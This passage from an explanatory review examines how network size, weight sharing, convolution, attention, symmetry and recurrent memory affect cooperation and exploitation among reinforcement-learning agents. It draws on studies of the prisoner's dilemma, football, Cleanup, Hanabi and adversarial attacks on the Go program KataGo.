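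The network for the whole team can represent every combination of actions, but in the climb game it has 729 outputs and usually failed to identify the best one in the available training. A more expressive design may therefore perform worse with the same amount of experience. These tests also kept the other agents' actions random throughout, whereas in real play an agent could learn that sending a telegram had become worthwhile because its teammates had all become idle.

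*QMIX* (2018) shows that a limit on what a method can represent can change which strategy agents learn in a two-step game. One agent's first move determines which of two payoff tables the pair will face. Agents trained with a method that adds their separate values learned a strategy with a reward of 7, while agents trained with QMIX, which combines the values more flexibly, learned the strategy worth 8. Both methods were trained with fully random exploration, which covered every part of the game, so the difference in what they could represent explains the result.

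### Networks whose size evolves

The researchers chose the network's size in all of these experiments. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012), McNally, Brown and Jackson let it evolve but penalized larger networks. They cited Harrald and Fogel's *Evolving continuous behaviour in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1996), among other network studies, but knew of no earlier study that had let network structure evolve freely in this way.

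Each agent's network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. It could have up to ten hidden units and ten memory units, each of which fed a hidden unit's previous value back into that unit. An agent with no hidden units repeated its first move throughout the game. Fifty agents played one another in each generation, and an agent's fitness was its average payoff minus a penalty for the number of units. The team ran ten populations for 50,000 generations in each of two games.

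In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated less on average, with a rank correlation of -0.23. There was almost no correlation (0.009) in the snowdrift game, where mutual defection is worse for a player than being exploited. That correlation was statistically significant mainly because the data covered so many generations. In both games, cooperation varied more as networks grew, and its highest levels rose.

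Cooperation also affected which network sizes did well, so the negative correlation doesn't show that extra units make agents defect. When nearly everyone defects, an agent needs few units to do the same. When cooperation is common, unconditional cooperators can spread because they avoid the penalty for a larger network, which then lets defectors spread. Selection for larger networks in the prisoner's dilemma was strongest while cooperation was rising from a low level, when agents benefited from telling co-players apart. McNally and colleagues describe the resulting cycles, in which size and cooperation influence each other. Their measure of size also counts memory units, so it mixes the effects of capacity and recurrence.

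### Size and the spread between runs

Network size can also affect how much training runs differ from one another. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, studied groups of five agents that played the prisoner's dilemma and could punish a co-player after each round. They repeated each experiment 20 times and compared networks with 64 and 128 hidden units. At the end of training, the 95% confidence interval for cooperation was much wider with 64 units than with 128, whether or not agents could choose their partners.

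The researchers used 128 units because the results were more consistent, but inconsistent results are also evidence about the effect of architecture. If ten runs ended at 90% cooperation and ten at 10%, the average would be 50%, although no run ended near that level. Someone who deployed a single group of such agents would need to know how likely each outcome was. The researchers also chose the training settings with the highest joint reward from 100 combinations, which may have favoured cooperation.

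Incentives had a larger effect in the same study. Every type of population ended in defection when punishing a defector left the punisher 3 points worse off, but populations with direct punishment learned to cooperate when the punisher gained 2 points instead. This 5-point difference determined whether cooperation emerged, whereas Dasgupta and Musolesi report that the smaller network reduced consistency.

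### One network for every agent

Researchers often train a single network and use it to control every agent, because this takes less computation and gives the network more experience to learn from. The agents can still behave differently, since each one feeds in its own observations, but any change in the weights affects all of them at once. A change that makes one agent more cooperative therefore tends to make its co-players more cooperative too. Whether this leads the agents to learn to cooperate depends on the training rule.

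In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its co-player's by 2. A player that cooperates with probability *p* against one that cooperates with probability *q* has an expected payoff of 2*q* − *p*. If *q* stays fixed, the slope of this payoff with respect to *p* is −1, and the player gains by cooperating less. If *q* must always equal *p*, the payoff becomes 2*p* − *p* = *p*. The slope is then +1, and both players gain by cooperating more.

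A standard policy-gradient rule makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. In this game, the expected push on *p* is the average reward after cooperating minus the average reward after defecting, or (2*q* − 1) − 2*q* = −1. Using the same weights for both players' moves doesn't change this result, because the co-player still chooses its move independently in each round. Two agents that share a network each contribute a push of −1, so the network learns to defect.

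The result changes if each agent learns from the sum of both players' rewards. Every act of cooperation adds 1 to the total, so the sum is *p* + *q* and the slope is +1 even when the agents have separate networks. An evolutionary search could instead score a set of weights by having it play against a copy of itself. Changing the weights then changes both players, so the search follows a slope of +1 even though each copy's score includes only its own reward.

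| Networks | What training rewards | Slope for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | The player's own reward | -1 |
| Shared | The player's own reward, with the co-player's move taken as given | -1 |
| Separate or shared | The sum of both rewards | +1 |
| Shared | The score of the whole network against a copy of itself | +1 |

Sharing weights therefore does not by itself make self-interested learners cooperate. The last row does not describe the evolving populations of McNally and colleagues either, because a mutation changed the mutant's strategy but not the strategies of the agents it played against. The table also covers only the immediate payoff. In a repeated game with memory, cooperating now can make a co-player more cooperative later, and agents using any of these rules can learn to take advantage of that.

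Work on richer games fits the row for summed rewards. According to *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), independent deep learners fail to cooperate in sequential social dilemmas, and adding other agents' rewards to an agent's own increases cooperation. The agents in that paper predict others' rewards from what the others do and from their own experience, instead of observing them directly. *SocialJax* (2025), a test suite for such games, includes learners with individual rewards, with and without shared weights, and learners with a common reward, so researchers can vary weight sharing and incentives separately.

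Q-learning should also favour defection here, because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating at any value of *q*. But a store of past experience can hide this advantage. Suppose half the stored rounds come from a period when all agents cooperated 90% of the time, and half from a period when they cooperated 10% of the time. Most of the stored acts of cooperation come from the first period, so their average reward is 0.64. Most defections come from the second, so their average reward is 0.36. A learner that cannot tell the periods apart would wrongly conclude that cooperating earns more. Sharing weights makes this error more likely, because it makes the agents' cooperation rates rise and fall together.

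### Exploration in a population with shared weights

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents that shared one Q-network with 96 hidden units. The agents stood on a 30-by-30 grid and played the prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. Each saw only its own and its neighbours' last moves, and its reward was its own average payoff. After 95,000 training steps, the researchers measured cooperation over 5,000 steps without learning and averaged the results over 30 seeds.

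The number *D* set the strength of the dilemma, and a player's expected payoff was (1 + *D*)*q* − *Dp*. Setting *D* to 1 gives the payoffs used above, but Weng and Lee tested values from 0.10 to 0.40, which made defecting less tempting. At *D* = 0.25, for example, the slope of the expected payoff in *p* is −0.25 when the co-player's behaviour is fixed, but still +1 when both players' behaviour changes together.

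The researchers varied exploration, the amount of randomness in the agents' choices during training, measured by a temperature. Higher temperatures made the two moves more equally likely. At *D* = 0.25, cooperation was relatively high up to an average temperature of about 0.2 and then fell steadily. The decline also appeared on grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents. Greater exploration lowered the highest value of *D* at which the population cooperated more than 55% of the time.

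Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network, which has to combine conflicting signals from agents in different situations. To test this, they randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90 and gave each group its own network. With these groups, the highest *D* that supported cooperation fell at first but partly recovered under strong exploration. However, the grouped agents cooperated so much less overall that the researchers had to lower the cut-off for cooperation from 55% to 15%. Less sharing may have made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but it did not restore the level of cooperation seen with one network.

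The experiment therefore shows that more exploration causes cooperation to collapse in this shared-network system, but it does not show that sharing is the reason, because it had no comparison group of agents with fully separate networks. Splitting the population also changed two things at once. Each agent now shared a network with only about one neighbour in ten, and each network learned from a tenth as many agents. Either change could explain the low cooperation in the grouped populations.

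Another of Weng and Lee's experiments suggests that a shared network and exploration are not enough to cause the collapse. When they kept the single network but gave it both the current temperature and the progress of training as inputs, cooperation held steady or rose slightly as exploration increased. Either input alone was much less reliable, and under strong exploration, adding only the temperature led to less cooperation than the original inputs did. The result with both inputs is also evidence against the idea that cooperation here comes mainly from mixing up experience from different periods of training, since a network that can distinguish those periods should be less prone to that error. Reciprocity is a more likely source, because the agents could respond to their neighbours' last moves.

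It is less clear how much random choices during the final measurement affected the results. The main tests used a temperature of 0.10 then. Weng and Lee describe an additional test as free of exploration, but they list its temperature as 1, which by their own formula would make choices more random. The pattern of interaction also mattered. In a small-world layout, where some agents play with distant partners, cooperation was low at every level of exploration, even though the neural network and the payoffs were the same.

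Weng and Lee also varied the size of the hidden layer. Larger networks cooperated more when exploration was weak, but networks of all sizes ended up at similarly low levels of cooperation when it was strong. Five past moves can form only 32 patterns, and 32 hidden units are enough to give each pattern its own response. The default network, with 96 units, could therefore already express every rule available to these agents, so the extra cooperation probably does not come from a wider range of possible strategies. Adding units beyond 32 can only change which rule the network learns and how reliably it learns it.

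## Convolution and the encoding of what an agent sees

The larger networks in Gathering and Wolfpack may have behaved differently because they were better at locating the other player in the image. Those networks had separate weights for every square. A convolutional network has to learn only once what a player looks like, which makes players much easier to detect. But it can have more trouble representing which player is which, how two distant players relate, and what shape a large group forms.

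### From a grid to an action

Images in Gathering are 16 by 21 squares. If each square has a red, green and blue value of 0 or 1, a three-by-three filter has a constant and 27 weights, one for each colour in each of the nine squares it covers. If co-players are red and apples are green, one possible filter has a weight of 1 on red in its central square, a weight of 1 on green in the square to the right, a constant of −1, and zeros elsewhere. Its output is 1 where a co-player stands immediately to the left of an apple, and 0 where only one of them is present.

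The filter's outputs from all positions form a new grid, which shows where the pattern occurs. If the player and the apple both move three squares down, the response does too. This property, in which a change to the input produces a matching change in the output, is called equivariance.

Further layers apply new filters to these grids, so their outputs can depend on larger areas, but these areas grow slowly. After ten layers of three-by-three filters, an output depends on squares up to ten steps away, which is just enough for a unit in the middle of the image to combine information from the left and right edges. It takes 20 layers for information from one edge to reach the other.

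Pooling merges neighbouring squares, for example by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block, so the next filter covers twice the distance. However, the largest value can be the same whether a block contains one player or two, and it does not depend on where in the block they stand.

Finally, fully connected layers turn the remaining values into a score or probability for each action. These layers have separate weights for each position, so they can relate distant squares, but they have to learn each relation separately for each set of positions. The 336 squares of the image form 56,280 pairs, and learning that a rival in one corner threatens an apple in another does little to teach the network the same relation elsewhere.

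| What can get lost | Why | Social behaviour that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Which co-player is which | A filter responds identically to players that look alike | Returning a favour or retaliating against the right player |
| Relations between distant agents | Each layer combines only nearby values | Dividing up work across a map, or passing to a distant teammate |
| The shape of a large group | Parts of an open line and a closed ring look the same up close | Noticing an encirclement, or joining one |
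| Exact positions and numbers | Pooling merges neighbouring squares | Aiming at a rival, or staying close to a hunting partner |

The difficulty of telling co-players apart often begins with the input. If three co-players have the same colour, a single image does not show which of them defected earlier, whatever the architecture. An agent that retaliates against one of them at random will hit an innocent player two times out of three. Even a small filter could distinguish the players if each had its own colour, so a failure to reciprocate when they share one is weak evidence against convolution.

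### Attention between teammates

In *Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shang, Espeholt and colleagues (2021) kept the convolutional layers but added connections between agents. They trained teams in Google Research Football, a simulated football game, and in Cleanup, a DeepMind Lab 2D game. Teammates shared the same network weights, and each received the whole map with its own position marked.

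The baseline passed each agent's image through convolutional layers and a fully connected layer, and each agent chose its action separately from its teammates. The other version replaced the fully connected layer with an attention module, which let each agent's decision draw on a weighted average of values computed for the whole team.

The researchers also tested training the network to predict each agent's own row and column at the next step. They used this objective during reinforcement learning and to pretrain networks on recorded games. It mostly made learning faster. A variant that predicted which rows and columns contained any player did worse in every comparison against the game's built-in opponent. This suggests that tracking individual agents helps, although predicting every player's location at once may just be harder.

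Attention mattered most in five-a-side football against a strong opponent that had learned through self-play. After 4.5 billion frames, only the teams with attention scored more than they conceded. The researchers then held a tournament among eight of the teams, four with attention and four without. In the 320 matches between the two groups, the teams with attention won 193, drew 76 and lost 51.

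The baseline did better against the built-in opponent, but mainly by exploiting a flaw in it. Both kinds of team could win the ball by tricking this opponent into offside positions. On a public league table, a convolutional team trained against the built-in opponent was rated 1048, compared with 1659 and 1630 for two trained through self-play. The teams with attention, which had trained against those two, were rated 1841 and 1992. The choice of training opponent made a bigger difference than attention, although the team rated 1048 had also trained for far fewer frames.

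Shang and colleagues say that attention led to more complex cooperation. As evidence, they cite the ability of teams with attention to beat the stronger opponent, along with replays and maps of the attention weights. In one frame, one player attended to the teammate with the ball while another attended to the teammate about to receive it. This is good evidence of better teamwork, but it does not show that the players became more willing to help, since the whole team benefited from every goal.

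The attention module changed how the network processed an image, but it also let each agent use information computed for its teammates when choosing an action, so the agents could in effect exchange messages. A version with attention over the parts of each agent's own map, but no links between agents, would show how much of the gain came from overcoming the limits of convolution.

In Cleanup, four agents eat apples, which grow more slowly the more mud there is in a river at the other end of the map. The game could have tested social dispositions if each agent had earned reward only for its own apples, because each would then have done best to leave the cleaning to others. Shang and colleagues instead made the group's total reward the goal. With pre-training, the teams with attention learned faster and more steadily than those without.

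None of these experiments isolates the effect of convolution on cooperation in a social dilemma, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one that does. Such an experiment would need individual rewards and networks of similar size that differ only in how they process the image. Giving co-players distinct colours in half the runs would help separate the effect of the network from that of the input.

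### Circular groups in Go

Go provides much better evidence on what convolution fails to represent. In this board game, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, a very strong open-source program with a convolutional network. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how much it reads ahead), but it loses to human amateurs.

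These losses show that KataGo can be exploited, not that it is disposed to exploit others. Go also leaves no room for cooperation, because one player's win is the other's loss. The adversary does exploit its opponent, but it has a smaller convolutional network of the same type as KataGo's, so convolution cannot explain the difference between them. A more likely reason is that the adversary trained only to beat one fixed opponent.

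Convolution was nevertheless a plausible cause of the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo's developer suggested the network had learned a local way of judging whether a group is alive, which fails for larger groups. For example, each layer might pass a count of liberties from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own. This would work along a line, but in a ring with four liberties the count could go round twice and reach eight, making a group in serious danger look safe.

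But a lack of range cannot be the whole explanation. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the developer describes adding a way to combine information from the whole board within a single layer. This made the network much stronger, but KataGo still misjudged rings. A summary of the whole board can help a program tell who is ahead without recording which stones connect to which.

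Tseng and colleagues tested the suspicion by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which a single attention layer can pass information between any two points on the board. They trained it from scratch through self-play. It reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. They then retrained the original adversary against it. The table compares the results with those for KataGo and two networks from a later study.

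| Network | Learned from | Adversary | Visits | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Self-play | Trained against it | 4,096 | 96% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after practice with rings | Self-play | Retrained against it | 4,096 | 65% |
| Vision transformer | Self-play | Original | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Self-play | Retrained against it | 65,536 | 78% |
| Convolution only | Human games | Original, starting from a ring | – | 70% |
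| Convolution and attention | Human games | Original, starting from a ring | – | 24% |

Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution does not cause the weakness, though they did not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture would fix it. Their result shows that a program can have the weakness without convolution, but not that the two architectures are equally vulnerable, because the transformer had only about 3% as much training as the 2022 KataGo network. The adversary's training also took more than four times as much computation as the transformer's, mostly because the adversary had already been trained to beat KataGo.

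The last two rows come from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), in which Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two ten-block networks on the same million human games. One used only convolutional blocks, while the other replaced three of them with attention blocks. The mixed network predicted the fate of rings more accurately and lost far fewer games from positions that already contained a ring. It also predicted the outcome of ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board, with 80% accuracy, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

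Architecture therefore affects how well a network recognizes large shapes, but the 24% figure is weak evidence of how the mixed network would fare against a new attack, because Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against it. When Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary against the vision transformer, the transformer's losses rose from 2.5% to 78%, even though it had more search in the second test.

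Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and still lost most of its games from ring positions, which complicates the case for self-play as the cause. Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely cause once convolution seemed to be ruled out, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore certain positions. Large rings are rare in both self-play and human games, so their rarity may matter more than where the games come from. Wu also attributes the problem partly to rare examples. In the Go Magic interview, he says that adding such positions by hand corrected the vast majority of KataGo's earlier mistakes, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved.

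The arrangement of layers can matter as much as the choice between convolution and attention. On a smaller board, Ju and colleagues compared five networks with the same number of weights, each made of four convolutional blocks and two attention blocks. The networks' win rates against a set of KataGo opponents ranged from 44% when an attention block came first to 61% when two convolutional blocks came before each attention block. A network with only convolution won 55%, and one with only attention won 40%. The published margins of error, about two percentage points, cover chance variation over 2,000 games but not differences between training runs, so the exact ranking could change with new seeds.

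KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to its training site, its developers released the first official transformer models in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in August. They describe these models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. There seems to be no published test of the new models against an adversary trained to beat them with rings.

### Symmetry and coordination with strangers

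Convolution builds one symmetry into a network, in that shifting the input shifts the output. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, apply the same idea to arbitrary labels. They use it to help agents coordinate in cross-play tests, which pair agents from separate training runs.

Their example is a game with ten levers. Nine pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, but only if both players choose the same lever. A pair that trains together can settle on any of the nine and earn 1 every time. If two such pairs swap partners, and each of the nine levers is equally likely, the new partners match only one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. An equivariant network cannot favour one of nine identical levers, so its best choice is the lever that pays 0.9, which a stranger with the same constraint will also choose.

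Muglich and colleagues can make any network *f* equivariant by averaging over a set *G* of relabellings:

*S*(*f*)(*x*) = (1/|*G*|) Σ *g*⁻¹ *f*(*g* *x*), summed over every *g* in *G*

For each relabelling *g*, the program relabels the input *x*, runs the network and reverses the relabelling in the output. It then sums the results. The relabellings must form a group, meaning that applying one after another gives a relabelling in the set, and that each can be undone by a relabelling in the set. Relabelling the input then only changes the order of the terms in the sum.

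The researchers tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on hints. The highest score is 25, and a team that makes three serious mistakes gets 0. The five card colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. The table shows scores for recurrent agents from four training methods, before and after averaging over ten of these relabellings.

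| Training method | With training partner | In cross-play | In cross-play, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified action decoding | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 23.15 | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| Other-Play, which relabels colours at random during training | 23.93 | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning, which discourages arbitrary conventions | 24.20 | 23.77 | 23.89 |

This test isolates architecture unusually well, because the learned weights stayed the same and only the structure around them changed. Cross-play scores rose for every method, although the evidence for the small gain with off-belief learning is weak. The Other-Play agents improved even though they had already trained on all 120 relabellings, which suggests that training on symmetrical examples had not made them fully equivariant. But the largest gain from averaging was about 3 points, and the training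 methods differed by 21 points in cross-play before averaging.

Averaging can also make a network's hints hard to interpret. If the network acts very differently under each relabelling, the average of its choices may be close to random. Averaging cannot remove conventions unrelated to the labels it averages over, such as always discarding the oldest card after a certain hint.

Some games require agents to break a symmetry. In the Platonia game that Castellini and colleagues used, a team of six earns a reward of 6 only if exactly one agent sends a telegram. If all six must follow the same rule with the same information, their best strategy is for each to send with probability 1/6. Exactly one then sends about 40% of the time, for an average reward of 2.4. To do better, the agents need some difference in what they observe or remember, such as whose turn it was last time.

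## Recurrence and memory in repeated games

Knowing whose turn it was last time can help identical agents coordinate. Memory matters even more in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent cannot return a favour or punish a defection without some record of it. That record can be a list of recent moves in the agent's input, or it can be stored in the hidden state of a recurrent network. If a co-player has neither, its next move cannot depend on what the agent just did, so the agent gets 1 more by defecting in every round and does not lower its later payoffs.

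### How long the game must last

Cooperating with grim is at least as good as defecting when the probability *p* of another round is at least 1/2, which is the same threshold as for tit-for-tat and means that the game lasts at least two rounds on average. Steady cooperation is again worth 1/(1 − *p*), while an agent that defects gets 2 at once and at most 0 in each later round. A more elaborate memory cannot lower this threshold, because the harshest possible punishment is to defect forever, which grim already does.

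An unreliable memory raises the threshold. Suppose a grim player notices each defection with probability *m* and keeps cooperating until it notices one. An agent that always defects then has an expected payoff of *V* = 2 + *p*(1 − *m*)*V*, since *p*(1 − *m*) is the chance that the game continues and the defection went unnoticed. Cooperating yields 1/(1 − *p*), which is at least as good as *V* when *p* ≥ 1/(1 + *m*). For cooperation to meet this condition, the game must last at least three rounds on average if grim misses half of all defections, and at least 11 if it misses nine in ten. A network that often forgets a co-player's moves could therefore still support cooperation, but only in longer games.

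### Memory in a hidden state

A single recurrent unit can play several reciprocal strategies. Let its hidden state *h* start at 0. After each round, the unit multiplies *h* by a weight *w* and adds 1 if the co-player defected. The agent defects whenever *h* is above 0.5. The table shows how many rounds the agent retaliates against a co-player that otherwise cooperates.

| Weight *w* | After one defection | After two defections in a row |
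|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 13 |
| 1 | Rest of the game | Rest of the game |

The agent plays tit-for-tat with a weight of 0 and grim with a weight of 1. With a weight between 0 and 1, it punishes repeated defections for longer than single ones, much as gradual tit-for-tat does. All four agents have the same architecture and differ only in one learned weight, so knowing that an agent is recurrent does little to help predict how forgiving it will be.

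A feedforward network that receives only the last ten rounds as input cannot use anything earlier. How much this matters depends on the strategy. *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Gaffney, Harper and Knight, 2019) defines memory depth as the smallest number of recent rounds, including the player's own moves, that a strategy needs to choose its next move. Tit-for-tat has a depth of one, and tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, has a depth of two. Go-by-majority cooperates if the co-player has cooperated at least half the time, so it needs the whole history. A ten-round window is too short for this strategy in a 100-round game, but a recurrent network can carry it out by keeping only a running total.

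An agent's number of states or units is a poor indicator of how far back its memory reaches. Gaffney and colleagues describe a machine with just two states. It always cooperates in one state and copies the co-player in the other, and each cooperation by the co-player switches it to the other state. After a long run of cooperation, its response to a defection depends on whether the run had an odd or even number of rounds, so its memory depth is infinite even though it stores only one bit.

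The weak results of Sandholm and Crites's recurrent networks also suggest that a network that can store the past does not necessarily learn to use it.

### When counting undermines cooperation

Better memory can make cooperation harder. In a game of exactly 100 rounds, an agent that can count the rounds does best to defect in the last one, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. If both agents expect this, neither gains by cooperating in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes mutual defection as the only equilibrium when players know the number of rounds, and cooperation as feasible when they don't.

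The game theorist Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players too simple to count to the last round can escape this reasoning. His players were finite-state machines with a cap on the number of states. Suppose two machines both play grim, which takes two states, and earn 100 points each over 100 rounds. A machine that defected only in round 100 would earn 101. Defecting from round 99 on would earn 98 + 2 + 0 = 100, the same as grim, and starting any earlier would earn less. To gain, a machine must cooperate exactly 99 times and then defect. It observes only cooperation until then, so it needs a separate state for each of the 100 rounds. If both machines have at most 99 states, neither can do better than grim.

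In Ariel Rubinstein's 1986 version of the infinitely repeated game, a player prefers the machine with fewer states whenever two machines earn the same. This preference undermines grim, the strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. Against a cooperative partner, grim never enters its punishing state, so a player can delete that state without earning less. The machine then cooperates unconditionally, and the partner can exploit it. McNally and colleagues saw something similar in their evolving networks, where a penalty on network size helped unconditional cooperators to spread, and defectors followed.

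Neyman's argument is relevant to current experiments because researchers often train agents on games of fixed length. Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds and considered this long enough for their small networks to behave as they would in an endless game. But a GRU with 128 hidden units has more than enough capacity to count 100 rounds, so the cooperation they found may depend on the network not learning to do so. A larger network, or the same one trained for much longer, might learn to defect in the final rounds. Its partner might then learn to defect slightly earlier, in which case extra memory would reduce cooperation.

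### When a longer memory gives no advantage

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson published a result that seems to make long memories of little use. In an indefinitely repeated game against an opponent that looks back one round, a player that looks back many rounds cannot get a better average score than some one-round strategy would. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) summarizes this as the shortest-memory player setting the rules of the game.

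The proof works by averaging. Suppose X reacts only to the previous round, while Y reacts to the previous two. Y always cooperates after two mutually cooperative rounds in a row, but only half the time if just the second was mutually cooperative. If 80% of mutually cooperative rounds follow another one, Y cooperates after 90% of them. The proof replaces Y with a player that reacts only to the previous round and cooperates with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation, with its probabilities after the other three outcomes averaged the same way. X cannot react to the difference because it doesn't look back far enough. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) explains intuitively that the short-memory substitute spends the same proportion of time in each state and so earns the same rewards.

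However, the substitute depends on X. The 80% in the example comes from how these two players behave together, and it would differ against another X. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) notes that the player with the longer memory does not know before the game which outcomes to average over. The theorem therefore covers how well an agent can do against a given co-player, but not how the agent finds out which co-player it has met. A long memory can help a great deal with that. A single round provides almost no evidence of a co-player's strategy, but if the co-player has copied the agent's last move ten times running, it is probably playing tit-for-tat, since one that chose at random would do this only once in 1,024 tries.

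Strategies that use memory this way succeeded before anyone tried the approach with recurrent networks. *The Art of War* (2014) introduces players that identify a co-player's strategy from the history of play and respond accordingly. They learn to cooperate with each other and can invade populations playing essentially any known strategy that depends only on the previous round.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, tested 164 strategies in pairs in a simulated population. At each step one player reproduced, with a probability that rose with its payoff, and its offspring replaced a randomly chosen player. Players with long memories outperformed many strategies that do well in two-player matches. The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes like those Harper and colleagues found. As a strategy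 spreads, its score against its own copies matters more, and recognizing those copies requires some memory of how the match began.

### Extortion with one round of memory

Press and Dyson also showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can enforce an unequal split. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after cooperating alone, 0.5 after defecting alone and 0 after mutual defection. The last column below shows how its probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next. After it cooperates alone, for example, that probability falls from 1 to 0.3, a change of −0.7.

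| Last round (agent's move first) | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Agent's payoff minus three times the co-player's | Change in the agent's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| CD | −1 | 2 | −7 | −0.7 |
| DC | 2 | −1 | 5 | +0.5 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last column is one tenth of the column before it. The last column is the change in the agent's probability of cooperating, which must average zero over a long game because a probability stays between 0 and 1. The second-to-last column must therefore average zero too, so the agent's average payoff is three times the co-player's, whatever the co-player does. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general formula, which replaces the 3 with an extortion factor that can be any number from 1 upwards.

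A co-player can still choose how large both payoffs are. If it always cooperates, the only outcomes are CC and DC. Let *q* be the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates. Then *q* = 0.8*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 5/7. The agent earns 5/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 2 = 9/7 per round, and the co-player earns 5/7 × 1 − 2/7 × 1 = 3/7.

If the co-player instead cooperates at random in a share *c* of rounds, the same method gives the co-player 3*c*/7 and the agent 9*c*/7. Under extortion, each unit increase in *c* therefore raises the co-player's payoff by 3/7 and the agent's by three times as much. Against a partner whose moves do not depend on its own, the co-player would lose 1 for each unit increase in *c*.

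Two copies of the extortioner do badly against each other. Each must earn three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn 0. After the first round of mutual defection, neither ever cooperates again. This is a serious weakness in a population, where a successful strategy increasingly meets itself. *The Art of War* cites work by Adami and Hintze, who found that the wider class of strategies that includes extortion is generally unstable under evolution, but can be effective if players can identify their opponents.

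But an extortioner facing another extortioner would do better by cooperating every time, earning 3/7 per round. If both players are still learning, each has a reason to become more cooperative.

### Agents that adapt within a game

Extortion works on a co-player that adjusts its behaviour to increase its own reward. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) highlights Press and Dyson's remark about strategies that "blindly adapt", a description that fits ordinary reinforcement learners well. An agent that anticipates how a co-player learns can steer it towards cooperation and keep the larger share of the reward.

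Weis and colleagues trace research on building such "learning-aware" agents. Foerster and colleagues (2018) and several later groups had agents calculate how their own behaviour would change the co-player's next weight update. This requires assuming a learning rule for the co-player, which is wrong if the co-player is learning-aware too. Lu and colleagues (2022), among others, treated many of the co-player's updates as one long game and let the agent learn by trial and error how to influence them. That avoids the calculation, but it divides agents into naive learners that update often and meta-learners that update slowly.

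In 2025 Meulemans and colleagues explained why learning-aware agents come to cooperate. Extortion is the best strategy against a naive learner, so agents that meet naive learners learn to extort and move away from mutual defection. When two extortioners meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. A population therefore needs both naive learners and extortioners for cooperation to develop.

Weis and colleagues showed with GRU agents that recurrence lets a single agent be both a naive learner and one that exploits naive learners. Within a game, the agent uses its hidden state to adapt to its co-player, as a naive learner would. Across games, it can learn through weight updates to exploit the same kind of adaptation in others.

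Half of each agent's games were against randomly drawn fixed strategies, which on average cooperate half the time whether the agent always cooperates or always defects. In the long run, always defecting therefore earns an average of 1 per round against them, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Always cooperating earns more than always defecting against only about 7% of these strategies, so the agents can't have learned to cooperate simply by copying what worked against them.

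To find the actual cause, the researchers trained both the predictive agents and the standard agents in stages. The standard agents used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a model-free method, meaning it improves the policy without learning to predict the game.

| Training partners | Predictive agents | Standard (A2C) agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategies only | Learned to find the best reply during the game | Same |
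| A frozen copy of the agent above | Extorted it, earning about 0.9 | Exploited it less regularly, earning about 1.25 |
| Two extorting agents together | Moved to cooperation | Moved towards cooperation, but some seeds fell back to defection |
| Half learners, half fixed strategies | Cooperated | Cooperated |
| Learners only | Defected | Defected |
| Half and half, with the co-player identified | Defected | Defected |

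The frozen agent's weights were fixed, but it could still adapt through its hidden state, which was enough to make it exploitable. The payoffs of 0.9 and 1.25 are not directly comparable, because each new agent faced a frozen agent of its own type. Weis and colleagues suggest that the predictive agent may have been harder to exploit, or that A2C may have found a better way to exploit its target. They also describe the A2C agent's play as a complex adversarial strategy, so the agent may have found quirks in one particular network instead of learning extortion in general.

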